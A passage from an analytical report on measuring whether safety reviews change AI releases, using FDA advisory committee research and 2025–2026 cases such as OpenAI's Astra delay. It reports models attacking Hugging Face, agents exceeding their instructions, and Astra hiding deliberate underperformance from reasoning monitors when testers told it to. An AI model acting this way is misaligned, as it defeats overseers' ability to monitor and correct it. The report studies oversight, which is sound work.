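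| Developers expect objections and fix all six models before the review | 20 | 20 | 100% | Undefined | 30% |
| Developers fix nothing, and the reviewers have no power and have stopped objecting | 20 | 20 | 100% | Undefined | 0% |
| Developers fix nothing, the reviewers object to six models, and the executives hold back three | 14 | 17 | 85% | 0.58 | 15% |

Influence here is the share of a company's 20 models whose release would have been different if the company had never held reviews. Reviews changed six of the 20 models at the company where developers fix problems early, but none at the company where reviewers have given up, which has six flawed models on sale. Both companies have perfect agreement and no blocked models, so the upper bound on the blocking rate is 14% for each. The first company's 30% influence is consistent with that bound because the bound applies only to models the reviewers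 block.

The company where reviewers object openly has the lowest agreement rate of the three, below a company whose reviews have no influence, but it ranks second on influence. It is the only one whose record contains clear evidence that executives sometimes overrule reviewers and sometimes accept their objections. Publishing agreement rates might therefore penalize the wrong companies, and a company that expected outsiders to rank it by agreement would have a reason to discourage objections.

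The 30% assumes that the developers made all six fixes because of the review, which would be hard to check in practice. They might have made some of them anyway, out of conscience or for fear of lawsuits and bad press. The agreement rate is 100% regardless, but the review's influence falls to 20% if they would have fixed two of the six models without it, and to zero if they would have fixed all six. In that last case, the company's models are just as safe as before.

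## How to estimate what a review caused

The same release can't happen both with and without a safety review, so estimating what the review caused requires a substitute for the missing case, such as a similar product that got different advice, or the same organisation before it changed its rules. Research on the FDA offers few good substitutes. Forrest and colleagues screened more than 10,000 records for studies of what, besides clinical evidence, affects the agency's drug approvals, and found only 15 that met their criteria. Ten of those mainly measured how fast the FDA approved drugs, and only one was designed to estimate the effect of advisory committee votes.

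### Comparing strong support with weak support

Lavertu and Weimer's *Federal Advisory Committees, Policy Expertise, and the Approval of Drugs* (2011) used FDA records on drugs and medical devices from 1997 to 2006. They measured a committee's support for a product by the share of members who voted yes, so a 12–1 vote counted as stronger support than a 7–6 vote. They separately modelled whether the FDA consulted a committee, whether it approved the product, and how long approval took.

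When a larger share of committee members voted yes, approval was more likely and the wait after the meeting was shorter. Forrest and colleagues report that these results held after Lavertu and Weimer controlled for other factors, such as special FDA status. The FDA was more likely to consult a committee when a drug had a new active ingredient, the political stakes were high, or its own staff were stretched. Consulting a committee did not make drug reviews longer.

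As with a simple agreement rate, good trial results could persuade both the committee and the FDA, so a researcher has to compare drugs with equally strong results. None of the factors that Forrest and colleagues list for Lavertu and Weimer's study directly measures the strength of those results. A drug's special status shows what kind of drug it is, but is little guide to how well it worked in trials.

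Lavertu and Weimer could also study referral and delay only for products the FDA later approved. If officials tended to skip the committee for products they had already decided to reject, the study would have missed that pattern.

Lavertu, Walters and Weimer (2012), in *Scientific expertise and the balance of political interests*, studied the committee that advises Medicare on which treatments to cover. Between 2005 and 2009, the votes of its scientific experts correlated with Medicare's decisions, and the votes of guest experts seemed to matter most when the committee disagreed. This is a little more persuasive than a simple match between votes and decisions, because the members all considered the same case. But the guest experts may just have read the evidence the way Medicare's officials did.

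An AI company scores its models on standard tests before the reviewers give their opinion. A researcher with access to the scores could look for pairs of models that did about equally well on the dangerous tasks but worried the reviewers to different degrees. If executives added more safeguards to the model that worried the reviewers more, the scores could not easily explain the difference. The review might still not be the cause, because the executives and the reviewers might each have noticed a danger that the tests missed.

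### Following one product through two decisions

Comparing the same drug across two votes removes many of the differences between drugs. Daval and colleagues found eight new drugs that went to a vote twice. Six of them, including the diabetes drug dapagliflozin, lost the first vote and won the second. The other two won both times. The FDA approved all eight after the second meeting.

Six drugs failed to reach the market after a no vote and reached it after a yes vote. This doesn't establish that the votes made the difference, because new trial results or a narrower proposal could have changed the minds of both the committee and the FDA. For the two drugs that won both votes, the first yes did not lead to approval before the committee met again, so something other than the direction of the vote must have changed.

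The eight approvals also have no comparison group, because no drug received a negative second vote. Nor was a positive second vote necessary for approval, since the FDA approved 20 other new drugs after a negative vote that no later committee had reversed. A better test would be to give two separate committees the same evidence at the same time and see whether the FDA acted differently when the committees disagreed.

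At an AI company, the nearest equivalent is one model that customers can use through different products. Suppose a company plans to launch a model on the same day in its own chatbot and as a service for software developers. The reviewers object only to the developer service, because a criminal could use it to send thousands of automated requests. The chatbot launches on time, and the developer service follows a month later with stricter limits. Since the chatbot launched on time, an unfinished model is unlikely to explain the delay.

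Comparing the two release routes doesn't rule out every other explanation. Executives might have recognized without the review that the developer service was riskier, or the company might have had enough computing power for only one route. A researcher would need the launch plan for each route from before the review, and ideally several such launches.

### Before and after a change in the rules

In August 2007, the FDA began having its committee members vote at the same time and explain their votes afterwards. Previously, they had voted aloud in turn, giving their reasons as they went. The new rule applied to every committee, whatever drug it was considering, so researchers could in principle use the change to separate the effect of the committees' advice from that of the drugs' quality.

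*Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* covers 563 meetings from 1999 to 2016, at which FDA committees voted on 1,091 questions. After the FDA changed its procedure, the share of unanimous votes fell from about 45% to 26%. With other differences between the meetings held fixed, the estimated fall was from 45% to 32%. Members also asked each other more questions and shared the speaking time more equally. Discussions covered a broader range, as measured by software, and this accounted for about half of the fall in unanimity. The change in procedure therefore affected the advice the FDA got.

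It is harder to tell whether the advice affected the FDA. Committees recommended 67% of new drugs before the change and 72% after it. The FDA approved 90% of the recommended drugs before the change and 94% after it. Neither difference was statistically significant.

The FDA followed 97.4% of unanimous recommendations but 81.8% of majority ones. If officials defer to a committee because it is united, they should defer less often when committees become less united. A fall of 19 percentage points in unanimity, multiplied by the gap of about 16 points between those rates, predicts that agreement would drop by about three points. The approval rate after a yes vote rose, but there were only 78 recommended drugs before the change and 155 after it. Allowing for chance, the true change could be anything from a fall of about four points to a rise of about 12. The data therefore can't show whether unanimity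 persuades the FDA or just tends to accompany easy decisions.

The bigger difficulty is that other things changed at the same time. On 27 September 2007, less than two months after the switch, President Bush signed the FDA Amendments Act, according to Hyman, Phelps & McNamara's *FDAAA 2007 Summary* (2022). Arnold & Porter's *The FDA Amendments Act of 2007* (2007) says the law let the FDA require new labels and binding plans to manage a drug's risks, and also dealt with advisers' conflicts of interest. The same law requires the FDA to refer a drug with a new active ingredient to a committee or explain why not, and Pink Sheet's *For FDA, An NME Advisory Committee Extravaganza?* reported signs that the agency was choosing to refer them. So after 2007 the committees may have had different members and considered different drugs, and the FDA had new ways to approve a risky drug with conditions.

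Even the voting change happened in stages. *Secret-Public Voting in FDA Advisory Committees* reports that members first voted by raising their hands, which let them see how their neighbours were voting, and switched to electronic voting a few months later.

No FDA committee kept the old system, so the researchers had no control group. Their findings on voting and discussion held up when they looked only at the three years on either side of the change, and when they compared meetings with the same chair. This makes a gradual trend a less likely explanation, but another rule introduced in the same few weeks could still explain the findings.

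Reforms to drug review have caused this kind of dispute before. Forrest and colleagues describe two studies that disagree about why the FDA began reviewing drugs faster after 1992, when drug companies started paying it fees. One, by Mary Olson, found that the fees cut the average review time by 34%, beyond the effect of the extra resources. The other, led by Daniel Carpenter, credited the larger staff and concluded that the source of the money hardly mattered.

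A researcher could compare releases before and after an AI company changes its rules, for example by letting its reviewers delay a launch. A second company that made no such change would help as a comparison. Suppose the share of releases to which the first company adds safeguards after a review rises from 20% to 50%, while at the second company it rises from 20% to 40%. The first company's rise alone suggests that the new rule had an effect of 30 percentage points, but subtracting the second company's 20-point rise leaves 10. If each company made ten releases before the change and ten after it, those 10 points equal one release.

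This method assumes that both companies would have changed by the same amount without the new rule. That may well be false, because AI companies copy each other's safeguards and often rewrite their rules after a scare. For example, if OpenAI's next few releases are more cautious, the reason may be its models' attack on Hugging Face rather than the revised framework.

### Votes decided by one member

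A drug that wins an FDA advisory committee vote 7–6 probably isn't much better than one that loses 6–7. If the FDA approves far more of the narrow winners than the narrow losers, the majority vote itself is probably affecting the agency's decisions. Economists use this approach, called a regression discontinuity design, to study close elections.

Comparing close votes works less well for advice than for elections. The loser of a close election doesn't take office, but an FDA official can see the full tally and may read either 7–6 or 6–7 as a sign that the experts are split. The official could take the committee very seriously and still approve drugs with either tally at the same rate. The committee also probably matters least when the vote is close, since Zhang and colleagues found that the FDA departs from its advisers more often when they are divided. A small effect in close votes would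 therefore be weak evidence about the effect of a 13–0 vote.

Committees also rarely split this evenly. Daval and colleagues found five exact ties in 12 years, and the FDA approved the drug in four of them. The FDA also appoints the temporary members, so drugs it favoured might end up just above the line more often than they would by chance. Before August 2007, the last member to speak could also know that the result depended on them.

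Capability thresholds might allow a similar comparison at AI companies, such as between models just above and just below OpenAI's High level. But the Safety Advisory Group doesn't rely on a single score and knows the consequences of its conclusion, so it could put a borderline model on whichever side it preferred. Even without that problem, the comparison would measure the effect of the company's rule about High models rather than the effect of the reviewers' advice.

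### Decisions made just before a deadline

If reviews catch real problems, reviewers who have to hurry should miss more of them. Researchers can test this using the deadlines the FDA was given under a fee system that began in 1992. The agency had to review nine out of ten applications on time or risk losing some of its fee income. The limit was six months for priority drugs and 12 months, later cut to ten, for others.

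Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, first showed that the deadlines changed the timing of the FDA's decisions, using data on 1,034 new drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. Once the deadlines existed, the monthly approval rate for priority drugs still under review was about eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month, it had fallen to about a twelfth of its sixth-month peak. Approvals did not bunch this way before 1992.

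They then followed 337 drugs after approval. Those the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of later receiving the agency's strongest warning, and 6.92 times the odds of leaving the market for safety reasons. Both estimates are imprecise, with standard errors that give plausible ranges of about 1.2 to 8.7 for the warnings and 1.5 to 32 for the withdrawals.

Carpenter and colleagues suspected that officials under deadline pressure rushed drug labels and had less time to consult outside advisers. They found some support for this, since drugs reviewed under the deadline system were less likely to go to an advisory committee before approval.

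But difficult drugs may take longer to review. If the FDA approves the easy ones early, the hard ones will pile up near the deadline, and they may be more dangerous however much time the reviewers have. Carpenter and colleagues tried to match similar drugs but acknowledged that this couldn't remove every hidden difference. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli reported several clear errors in the data. After they corrected these and added factors that they considered obvious omissions, the link between deadlines and safety problems was no longer statistically significant. They object to the claim about safety, which is separate from the finding that approvals bunch near the deadline. It would be unwise to rely on the safety claim until the dispute is settled.

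An announced launch date puts time pressure on an AI company's reviewers. A researcher could compare models whose review ended a day or two before launch with those whose review ended weeks before, counting the safeguards added before launch and the emergency fixes needed afterwards. If hurried reviews led to fewer safeguards and more fixes, that would suggest reviewers do useful work when they have enough time.

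Comparing rushed models with others could easily mislead. A company may rush its most advanced models because competitors are close behind, and those models may be riskier anyway. They also attract more users and more people trying to break them, so the public will find more of their flaws. The best release dates for this comparison are ones the company chose for unrelated reasons, such as the date of an annual conference it had booked before anyone knew how the model would turn out.

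### Tracing a single decision

All these comparisons need more cases than an AI company is likely to provide for years. Process tracing instead studies one decision closely. The researcher lists the possible explanations, works out what dated evidence each would probably have left, and checks which explanation best fits the record. Forrest and colleagues found one work on FDA approvals that used process tracing, Carpenter's 2010 book *Reputation and Power*, which draws on archives and interviews.

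Suppose a company plans to release a model on 1 June but releases it on 20 June with a new filter. The reviewers had objected to the model, but the delay could have had at least two other causes.

| Possible cause of the delay | Evidence that would support it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewers' objection | The objection came before the date moved, and engineers started on the filter after it | A message moving the launch before the reviewers had seen the model |
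| A shortage of computing power | Warnings about capacity in May, and delays to other products | Plenty of spare capacity on 1 June |
| A rival's launch | Executives discussing the rival's plans when they moved the date | Nobody at the company knew the rival's plans at the time |

Political scientists use the term "hoop test" for a test that can rule an explanation out but can't prove it. If the objection came after the date had moved, it didn't cause the move. If it came before, it might have, but so might many other things that happened in May. A "smoking gun" is evidence that strongly supports an explanation but whose absence does little to weaken it. A message from the chief executive ordering staff to hold the launch until the filter satisfied the reviewers would come close to proving that the reviewers caused the delay. Without such a message, they might still have caused it, since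 the chief executive could have given the order in person.

The explanations can also be true together. A shortage of computing power might account for the first week, and the filter for the rest.

Dated records from the eteplirsen case suggest that Janet Woodcock's staff delayed the approval. They also show that the staff's final written reviews came too late to shape her initial view. A researcher could not have learned either of these things from the committee's vote and the approval date alone.

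Records made at the time deserve more trust than later accounts. A company that explains a delay after the launch already knows the outcome, and may prefer to credit its safety team rather than admit that its computers were overloaded. Reviewers may also overstate their own part.

### How much one pause should change your mind

A single case is seldom conclusive, but Bayes' rule shows how far it should shift an opinion. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that a company's safety review can change a release against the company's wishes. The outsider then watches one release for a pause that loses the company money or customers. The chance of such a pause is 30% if the review has this power and 5% if it doesn't, since a company might pause for other reasons. These numbers are made up to show the method.

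If the outsider sees a pause, the chance that the review has force becomes

(0.50 × 0.30) ÷ (0.50 × 0.30 + 0.50 × 0.05) = 0.86

If there is no pause, it becomes

(0.50 × 0.70) ÷ (0.50 × 0.70 + 0.50 × 0.95) = 0.42

A pause raises the probability that a company's review has force from 50% to 86%, because pauses are six times as likely at companies whose reviews have force. A release without a pause lowers the probability only to 42%, because most releases go ahead without one at either kind of company.

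The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Assumption | Chance of a pause if the review has force | Chance if it doesn't | Belief after a pause | Belief after no pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 30% | 5% | 86% | 42% |
| Companies sometimes pause for publicity | 30% | 15% | 67% | 45% |
| Developers fix most problems before the review | 10% | 5% | 67% | 49% |

The starting opinion matters as well. Somebody who began at 20% would reach only 60% after a pause in the original example.

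Several releases in a row without a pause are more informative than one. After five, the probability falls from 50% to 18% under the original assumptions, if the releases are independent. But if developers fix most problems early, as in the last row, it falls only to 43%. An outsider who overlooks fixes made in anticipation of a review could therefore become quite confident that the review is ineffective when it is working well.

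An outsider can also easily count the same evidence twice. If a company announces a pause and ten newspapers report it, the outsider has still seen one pause. Two pauses over the same flaw in the same model provide little more evidence than one.

Secrecy affects the two results differently. Suppose outsiders hear about only half of all pauses, whether or not the review has force. Hearing of a pause still raises the probability to 86%, because a pause they hear about remains six times as likely at a company whose review has force. Hearing of none lowers it only to 47%, because a pause may have gone unreported. If companies publicise only the pauses that make them look responsible, hearing of a pause also becomes weaker evidence.

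## Releases delayed, restricted or changed after a safety finding

Between May 2025 and September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic changed the timing or terms of at least eight releases for stated safety reasons. Usually they added safeguards or limited who could use the model, and in a few cases they held it back for weeks. Most of these changes have another possible explanation, such as a public embarrassment, a request from the White House or a shortage of computing power.

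The best-documented case is Astra, a model that OpenAI delayed in August 2026 and released in September.

### How OpenAI delayed Astra

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face. Astra was not involved. In August, OpenAI said that immediately after the incident it had stopped running advanced models on its research computers in any job that could execute code or use internet tools. It then let the jobs resume one at a time as engineers secured them. It also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release.

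On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded from tests and expert assessments that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. A model reaches that threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

OpenAI announced the conclusion the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, a White House official said OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration of their plans to delay the release".

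By 18 August the two-week training pause was over, but OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run and much of the other work on Astra were still on hold. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it monitored. It said the security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused parts of its AI development over safety.

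The large run restarted on 28 August. Four days later, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the Critical threshold and judged the safeguards good enough for release. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after announcing that it might be Critical.

The delay did not necessarily last those 27 days, because OpenAI had not published a launch date and Axios described the timing as unclear even before the pause. OpenAI lost about three weeks if it had planned to launch in mid-August, and no time if it had planned to launch in early September. OpenAI says it delayed parts of the release, and the White House official's remark shows that it was telling others so at the time. The remark is better evidence than an explanation given after the launch, though the official was presumably relying on what OpenAI had said.

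The pause in the largest training run should not count towards the delay. OpenAI was holding back that kind of run for future versions of Astra, so the version it released in September did not depend on it.

### What customers got

OpenAI released Astra in stages. Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that a limited set of organisations in Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for vetted cybersecurity users, got it first, and that paying ChatGPT customers and software developers were to follow within days. Notebookcheck reported that subscribers to the cheaper Plus plan got the model a day later, but only in OpenAI's tools for longer tasks and for coding. Using it in ordinary chat required the more expensive Pro plan. That limit looks like a commercial decision, since anyone who wanted to misuse the model could pay for Pro.

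The restriction on hacking help is more clearly about safety. Thurrott's *OpenAI Releases New GPT-6 Astra Frontier Model* quotes OpenAI as saying that the launch version would review and patch code but refuse more advanced tasks, such as writing a program that shows how to exploit a flaw. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the ordinary version completed 2.4% of requests for such programs in tests, while Daybreak Blue, a version for approved defenders, completed 92%.

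Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had almost the same split, with 5% for the ordinary version and 90% for Daybreak Blue. Astra therefore counts as "access restricted" compared with a release that gives everyone its full abilities, but the restriction barely changed from the previous release. OpenAI had probably always meant to keep it, in which case the August finding did not cause it. The finding may still have affected who got Daybreak Blue and when, because OpenAI at first offered advanced cybersecurity work only to a small group of testers.

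The added safeguards are easier to identify. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of disguised hacking requests, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. The gap probably exaggerates the improvement, since OpenAI built the test from attacks designed to succeed against its earlier models. OpenAI also extended its internal monitoring system to customers. When the model uses tools, the system reads its reasoning and actions, and can pause or end a task if the model seems to be exceeding its instructions. The system does not cover every way of connecting to Astra, and because it runs alongside the model, some harm could happen before it intervenes.

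Testing led to smaller fixes too. OpenAI searched for new ways around the safeguards, found some that got Astra to help develop exploits, and added protections against them. A working review should produce fixes like these, though neither the launch date nor the customer list would reveal them.

On 22 September OpenAI released two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, with the same safeguards it had used for GPT-5.6. It rated both High in cybersecurity, whereas it had rated Astra Critical. OpenAI faced much the same public pressure that month as it had at Astra's launch, so pressure alone doesn't easily explain why Astra got more protection. Astra's Critical rating probably explains part of the difference. This is evidence that OpenAI followed its rule for Critical models, but it doesn't show whether its advisers changed anyone's mind.

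### What the system card reveals about the review

The system card for Astra describes dozens of tests but has only one sentence on how the advisers and executives used them. According to that sentence, an internal Safeguards Report informed the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and the leadership's decision that the safeguards were sufficient for a public launch.

The group made a recommendation, and the wording suggests that the leadership agreed with it. OpenAI does not say when the group made the recommendation or what it was. The group may have rejected an earlier set of safeguards and had the engineers revise them, or it may have first seen a finished plan on 2 September and approved it within hours. Either way, Astra would probably count as a case of agreement between the group and the leadership.

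The card gives more detail about internal deployment. OpenAI introduced tests of Astra's behaviour that could block its use inside the company, followed by a period of limited use before more staff could use it as a coding agent. The tests seem to have had real authority to block internal use, although OpenAI does not report whether Astra ever failed one.

Other findings in the same review had less effect. Astra did not reach Critical in biology, so OpenAI kept its existing protections there. More troublingly, Astra had become harder to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling its written reasoning, which OpenAI's monitors read for signs of trouble. When testers told Astra to do badly on purpose and hide it, the monitors usually missed it. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Astra followed instructions about how to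 write its reasoning 93% of the time, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute ran out of time to test how well Astra could evade monitoring as an agent.

OpenAI called the decline serious but released the model anyway. It argued that the worst results came from tests in which people had told Astra to evade the monitors, and that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break security rules. That may be a sound reason, but according to the public record, the release changed a lot in response to one finding and little, if at all, in response to another, a difference that a single grade for the whole release would hide.

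### How much the Hugging Face incident explains

Published accounts attribute OpenAI's August training pause to the Hugging Face incident rather than to tests showing that Astra was dangerous. *Path to Astra* puts the two-week pause after the incident and gives the need to secure the training systems as the reason. Fortune (2026) also ties the pause to the incident, and reports that the evidence about Astra led to further restrictions. At the Black Hat security conference, earlier in the week of the Astra announcement, a member of OpenAI's technical staff said the company had started "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", so the finding about Astra cannot have caused that slowdown.

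OpenAI told reporters on 18 August that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", though it said the incident had made the work more urgent. This makes it harder to tell how much the incident influenced the safeguards. OpenAI has a reason to play down that influence, because raising its standards as its models improve looks better than raising them because a model caused trouble.

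Some measures do fit the finding that Astra might be Critical. OpenAI had already required its new monitoring for training and tests with tools. After the finding, it extended the requirement to every use of Astra with tools and paused Astra work that didn't meet the new rules. Astra took no part in the incident, so OpenAI would have had less reason to single it out if it had been responding to the incident alone. OpenAI's framework also required safeguards during the development of a Critical model, and if the company had ignored that rule after announcing the finding, anyone could have pointed it out.

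Even so, the incident could have affected the finding. "Cannot rule out" is a judgement, and people who had just watched their models attack another company may have been more willing to make it and to follow the rule. Nobody knows whether OpenAI would have slowed Astra down without the incident.

It seems most likely that the incident caused the training pause and the finding caused most of the extra security around Astra. Both probably contributed to the later release date, but the public evidence doesn't show how much of the delay each caused.

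This also limits how much an outsider should infer from the pause about OpenAI's reviews in general. In the earlier made-up example, one pause raised the outsider's belief that the review has force from 50% to 86%. But after a public failure, a company with a weak review might well pause too. If the chance of a pause were 80% with a forceful review and 60% with a weak one, a pause would raise that belief only from 50% to 57%.

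### Other reasons OpenAI might have paused

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* describes several other pressures on OpenAI. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public and faced a voluntary federal review of new models. OpenAI had also lost several senior safety staff. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, thought OpenAI was making a legitimate effort to avoid releasing misaligned models. He also argued that more of its researchers would have left if it had not paused.

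If Freedman is right, safety staff influenced the release partly through the threat of resignation, and that influence would not come from the review. A company whose review has no power to delay a release could still slow down to avoid losing the people who run it. If the staff who cared most had already left, a company could also have a strong review and not slow down.

Publicity is another possibility, since announcing that a model may be too dangerous to release also advertises how capable it is. When Astra came out, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the safety work had taken extra time but that users would find the model "worth the wait". The company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters, "Welcome to the AGI era." (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that matches human abilities.)

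But if OpenAI had wanted only publicity, it could have announced the finding and carried on training. Instead, it stopped work its researchers wanted to do, paid for a great deal of extra monitoring, and warned customers that the new safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate tasks. It did this just after Anthropic had said that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary.

Competition may have had more to do with when the delay ended. Anthropic, Meta and Google all announced updates to leading models in the week that OpenAI released Astra. OpenAI may have chosen that week because its safeguards were ready, or because it didn't want its competitors to get all the attention. Determining which would require knowing when the engineers finished the safeguards and when the executives picked the date.

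### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra less than four weeks after releasing its predecessor, Astra. On 28 September, the company said the new model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. The company attributed the decision to concerns its researchers had raised.

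This is the closest public case to executives giving way after staff objected to a model. Jain's explanation concerned the model's behaviour and did not mention a capability threshold, so the decision probably took more judgement than applying a written rule. OpenAI did not say whether the Safety Advisory Group had recommended the decision.

The timing also makes the decision harder to interpret. A week before the announcement, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that some of its agents had exceeded their instructions. The day after the announcement, AI executives were due to meet President Trump in Washington, and Altman was due to address OpenAI's annual conference for software developers. OpenAI might have found it useful to hold back a model just before facing questions about safety. But a developer conference is an obvious place to launch a model,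 so not having it there was probably a disadvantage.

The reports also differ on what OpenAI had decided. The Associated Press called it a delay, while CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* said the company had "chosen not to release" the model. By 17 November OpenAI had published a system card for GPT-6.2. The right grade is "delayed", by about seven weeks, if GPT-6.2 is essentially GPT-6.1 with its behaviour repaired, and "cancelled" if OpenAI abandoned GPT-6.1 and trained something different. We can't tell which happened from the version numbers, because companies choose them partly for marketing.

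### A restriction requested by the White House

In June 2026 OpenAI restricted another model, GPT-5.6, at the government's request. CNN's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* (2026) cited a source who said officials wanted the company to offer the model only to a small number of government-approved partners because of its advanced capabilities. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) described a plan to approve access customer by customer. The next day, *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6* (Combs, 2026) reported that OpenAI had agreed.

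The grade is "access restricted", but the restriction was temporary. By early September, GPT-5.6 Sol was the best model available to Plus subscribers in ChatGPT's chat window.

OpenAI's own review may have influenced the release indirectly, by supplying the evidence that worried the officials, or it may have had no part because the officials acted on their own information. A researcher who looked only at the release would see the same small group of customers in both cases, and might credit OpenAI's reviewers with a decision that the White House had pushed for.

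The same problem could affect Astra and later models. The government finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. As long as the terms are secret, outsiders can't tell which delays come from a company's reviewers and which from federal testers.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Fable 5

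Anthropic had restricted a model for similar reasons in April 2026. Claude Mythos Preview was much better at hacking than earlier models, so Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, to let them secure their software.

Anthropic could have had other motives for the restriction. A very large model is expensive to run, so a company short of computing power might prefer a small group of customers. Withholding a model from the public also creates an air of mystery around it. Epoch AI, a research organisation, examined the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend, but it was unclear how much better the model was in practice at finding them. Anthropic's stated reason therefore had some basis.

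Anthropic's choice of customers also fits the safety explanation fairly well. It chose organisations for their role in defending software, which makes sense if it was worried that attackers would soon have similar tools. A company that was merely short of computers would probably sell access to whoever paid most.

On 9 June Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use. Its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), describes safeguards that can send a request, such as one for help with a risky hacking task, to a weaker model. Dianne Penn, an Anthropic product manager, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with this release.

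The two releases are best scored separately, Mythos Preview as "access restricted" and Fable 5 as "safeguards added". The roughly two months between them count as a delay only if Anthropic had otherwise meant to sell such a model to everyone in April. It may have needed the time anyway to make the model cheaper or finish its training.

### Stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4

The effect of a safety finding is easier to isolate in an older Anthropic case. The company released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with stronger protections, called AI Safety Level 3. Its policy at the time required them for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic wrote in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it had ruled out this ability in earlier models but could not rule it out in Opus 4,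 though it had not established that Opus 4 had it.

The protections included filters that check conversations and block help with such weapons, and tighter security to prevent theft of the model. This counts as "safeguards added" on the outcome scale. There is no sign that the finding changed the launch date.

On the same day, Anthropic released a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, without the new protections because it judged that the model didn't need them. The two models had different test results and different safeguards. Publicity and outside pressure don't easily explain the difference in safeguards, because both models came from the same company and faced the same competitors and news coverage. As with Astra and its cheaper related models, the comparison mostly shows that the company applied its rule.

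The effect of the final review of Opus 4 is less clear. Anthropic had been developing its filters for months and had published research on them early in 2025. If the reviewers had cleared the model completely in May, the company might have switched the filters on anyway, as a trial or to be safe. Anthropic developed them early because the policy would eventually have required them, so the policy may have changed the release far more than the review did.

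### OpenAI's biology safeguards and open-weight model

OpenAI prepared similarly for its own biology threshold. In June 2025, as its models approached the High level, it described the safeguards, testing and security it was putting in place. In July it launched ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks for users. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card* (2025), this was the first release the company treated as High in biology. It did so as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the product could help a beginner cause severe biological harm.

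The release counts as "safeguards added" for the same reasons as Opus 4. Much of the work was done before the formal decision.

OpenAI twice postponed a model whose weights it planned to publish, and gave a different reason each time. *OpenAI’s open model is delayed* (Zeff, 2025) reports that on 10 June 2025, Altman said the model would arrive later in the summer because the research team had done something "unexpected and quite amazing". In July he postponed it again to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Indefinitely Delays Open-Weight Model Launch*.

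AI models often run late for reasons unrelated to safety, and the June delay is an example. Without Altman's explanations, an outsider would have seen only two postponements of the same model about a month apart.

Safety may not have been the only reason for the July delay. On the same day, the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K2, an open model that reportedly beat one of OpenAI's models on several coding tests. Samaa TV reported that Aidan Clark, the OpenAI vice president in charge of the project, called his team's model "phenomenal" in capability but said the company wanted to be proud of it "along every axis". That could include safety, but it could also include how well the model competed with Moonshot's.

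OpenAI ran the extra tests before publishing the model on 5 August. It trained a version to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, to see what a malicious user might achieve with the weights. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that even this version did not reach the High level. The group's conclusion is public, which is unusual. The case counts as "delayed", by about three and a half weeks, even though the review ended in a clearance.

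### Earlier cases and other companies

Companies held models back before they had formal safety frameworks. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early text generator, for fear that people would use it to produce deceptive text. The company released larger versions in stages and published the full model that November. Some researchers suspected a publicity stunt, and they have suspected the same of several models withheld since.

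In June 2023 Meta announced Voicebox, a system that could imitate a person's voice from a short recording, but decided not to release the model or its code, citing the potential for misuse. Meta had not announced a plan to release Voicebox, so this may not have been a cancellation. Research laboratories often describe systems they never intend to distribute, and they may prefer to cite a risk of misuse than to say they have no interest in a release.

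GPT-2 and Voicebox are not good tests of today's reviews, because GPT-2 could do very little by current standards and Voicebox was a specialised research system rather than a general-purpose model. OpenAI and Anthropic announce many of their safety decisions, but a company that quietly added a filter or changed a release date would leave little public evidence. The shortage of recent examples from other companies is therefore weak evidence that their reviews have no effect.

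### Which changes are common

The grades below describe how each release changed. They do not assume that the company's review caused the change.

| Release | Stated concern | What changed | Grade | Main rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
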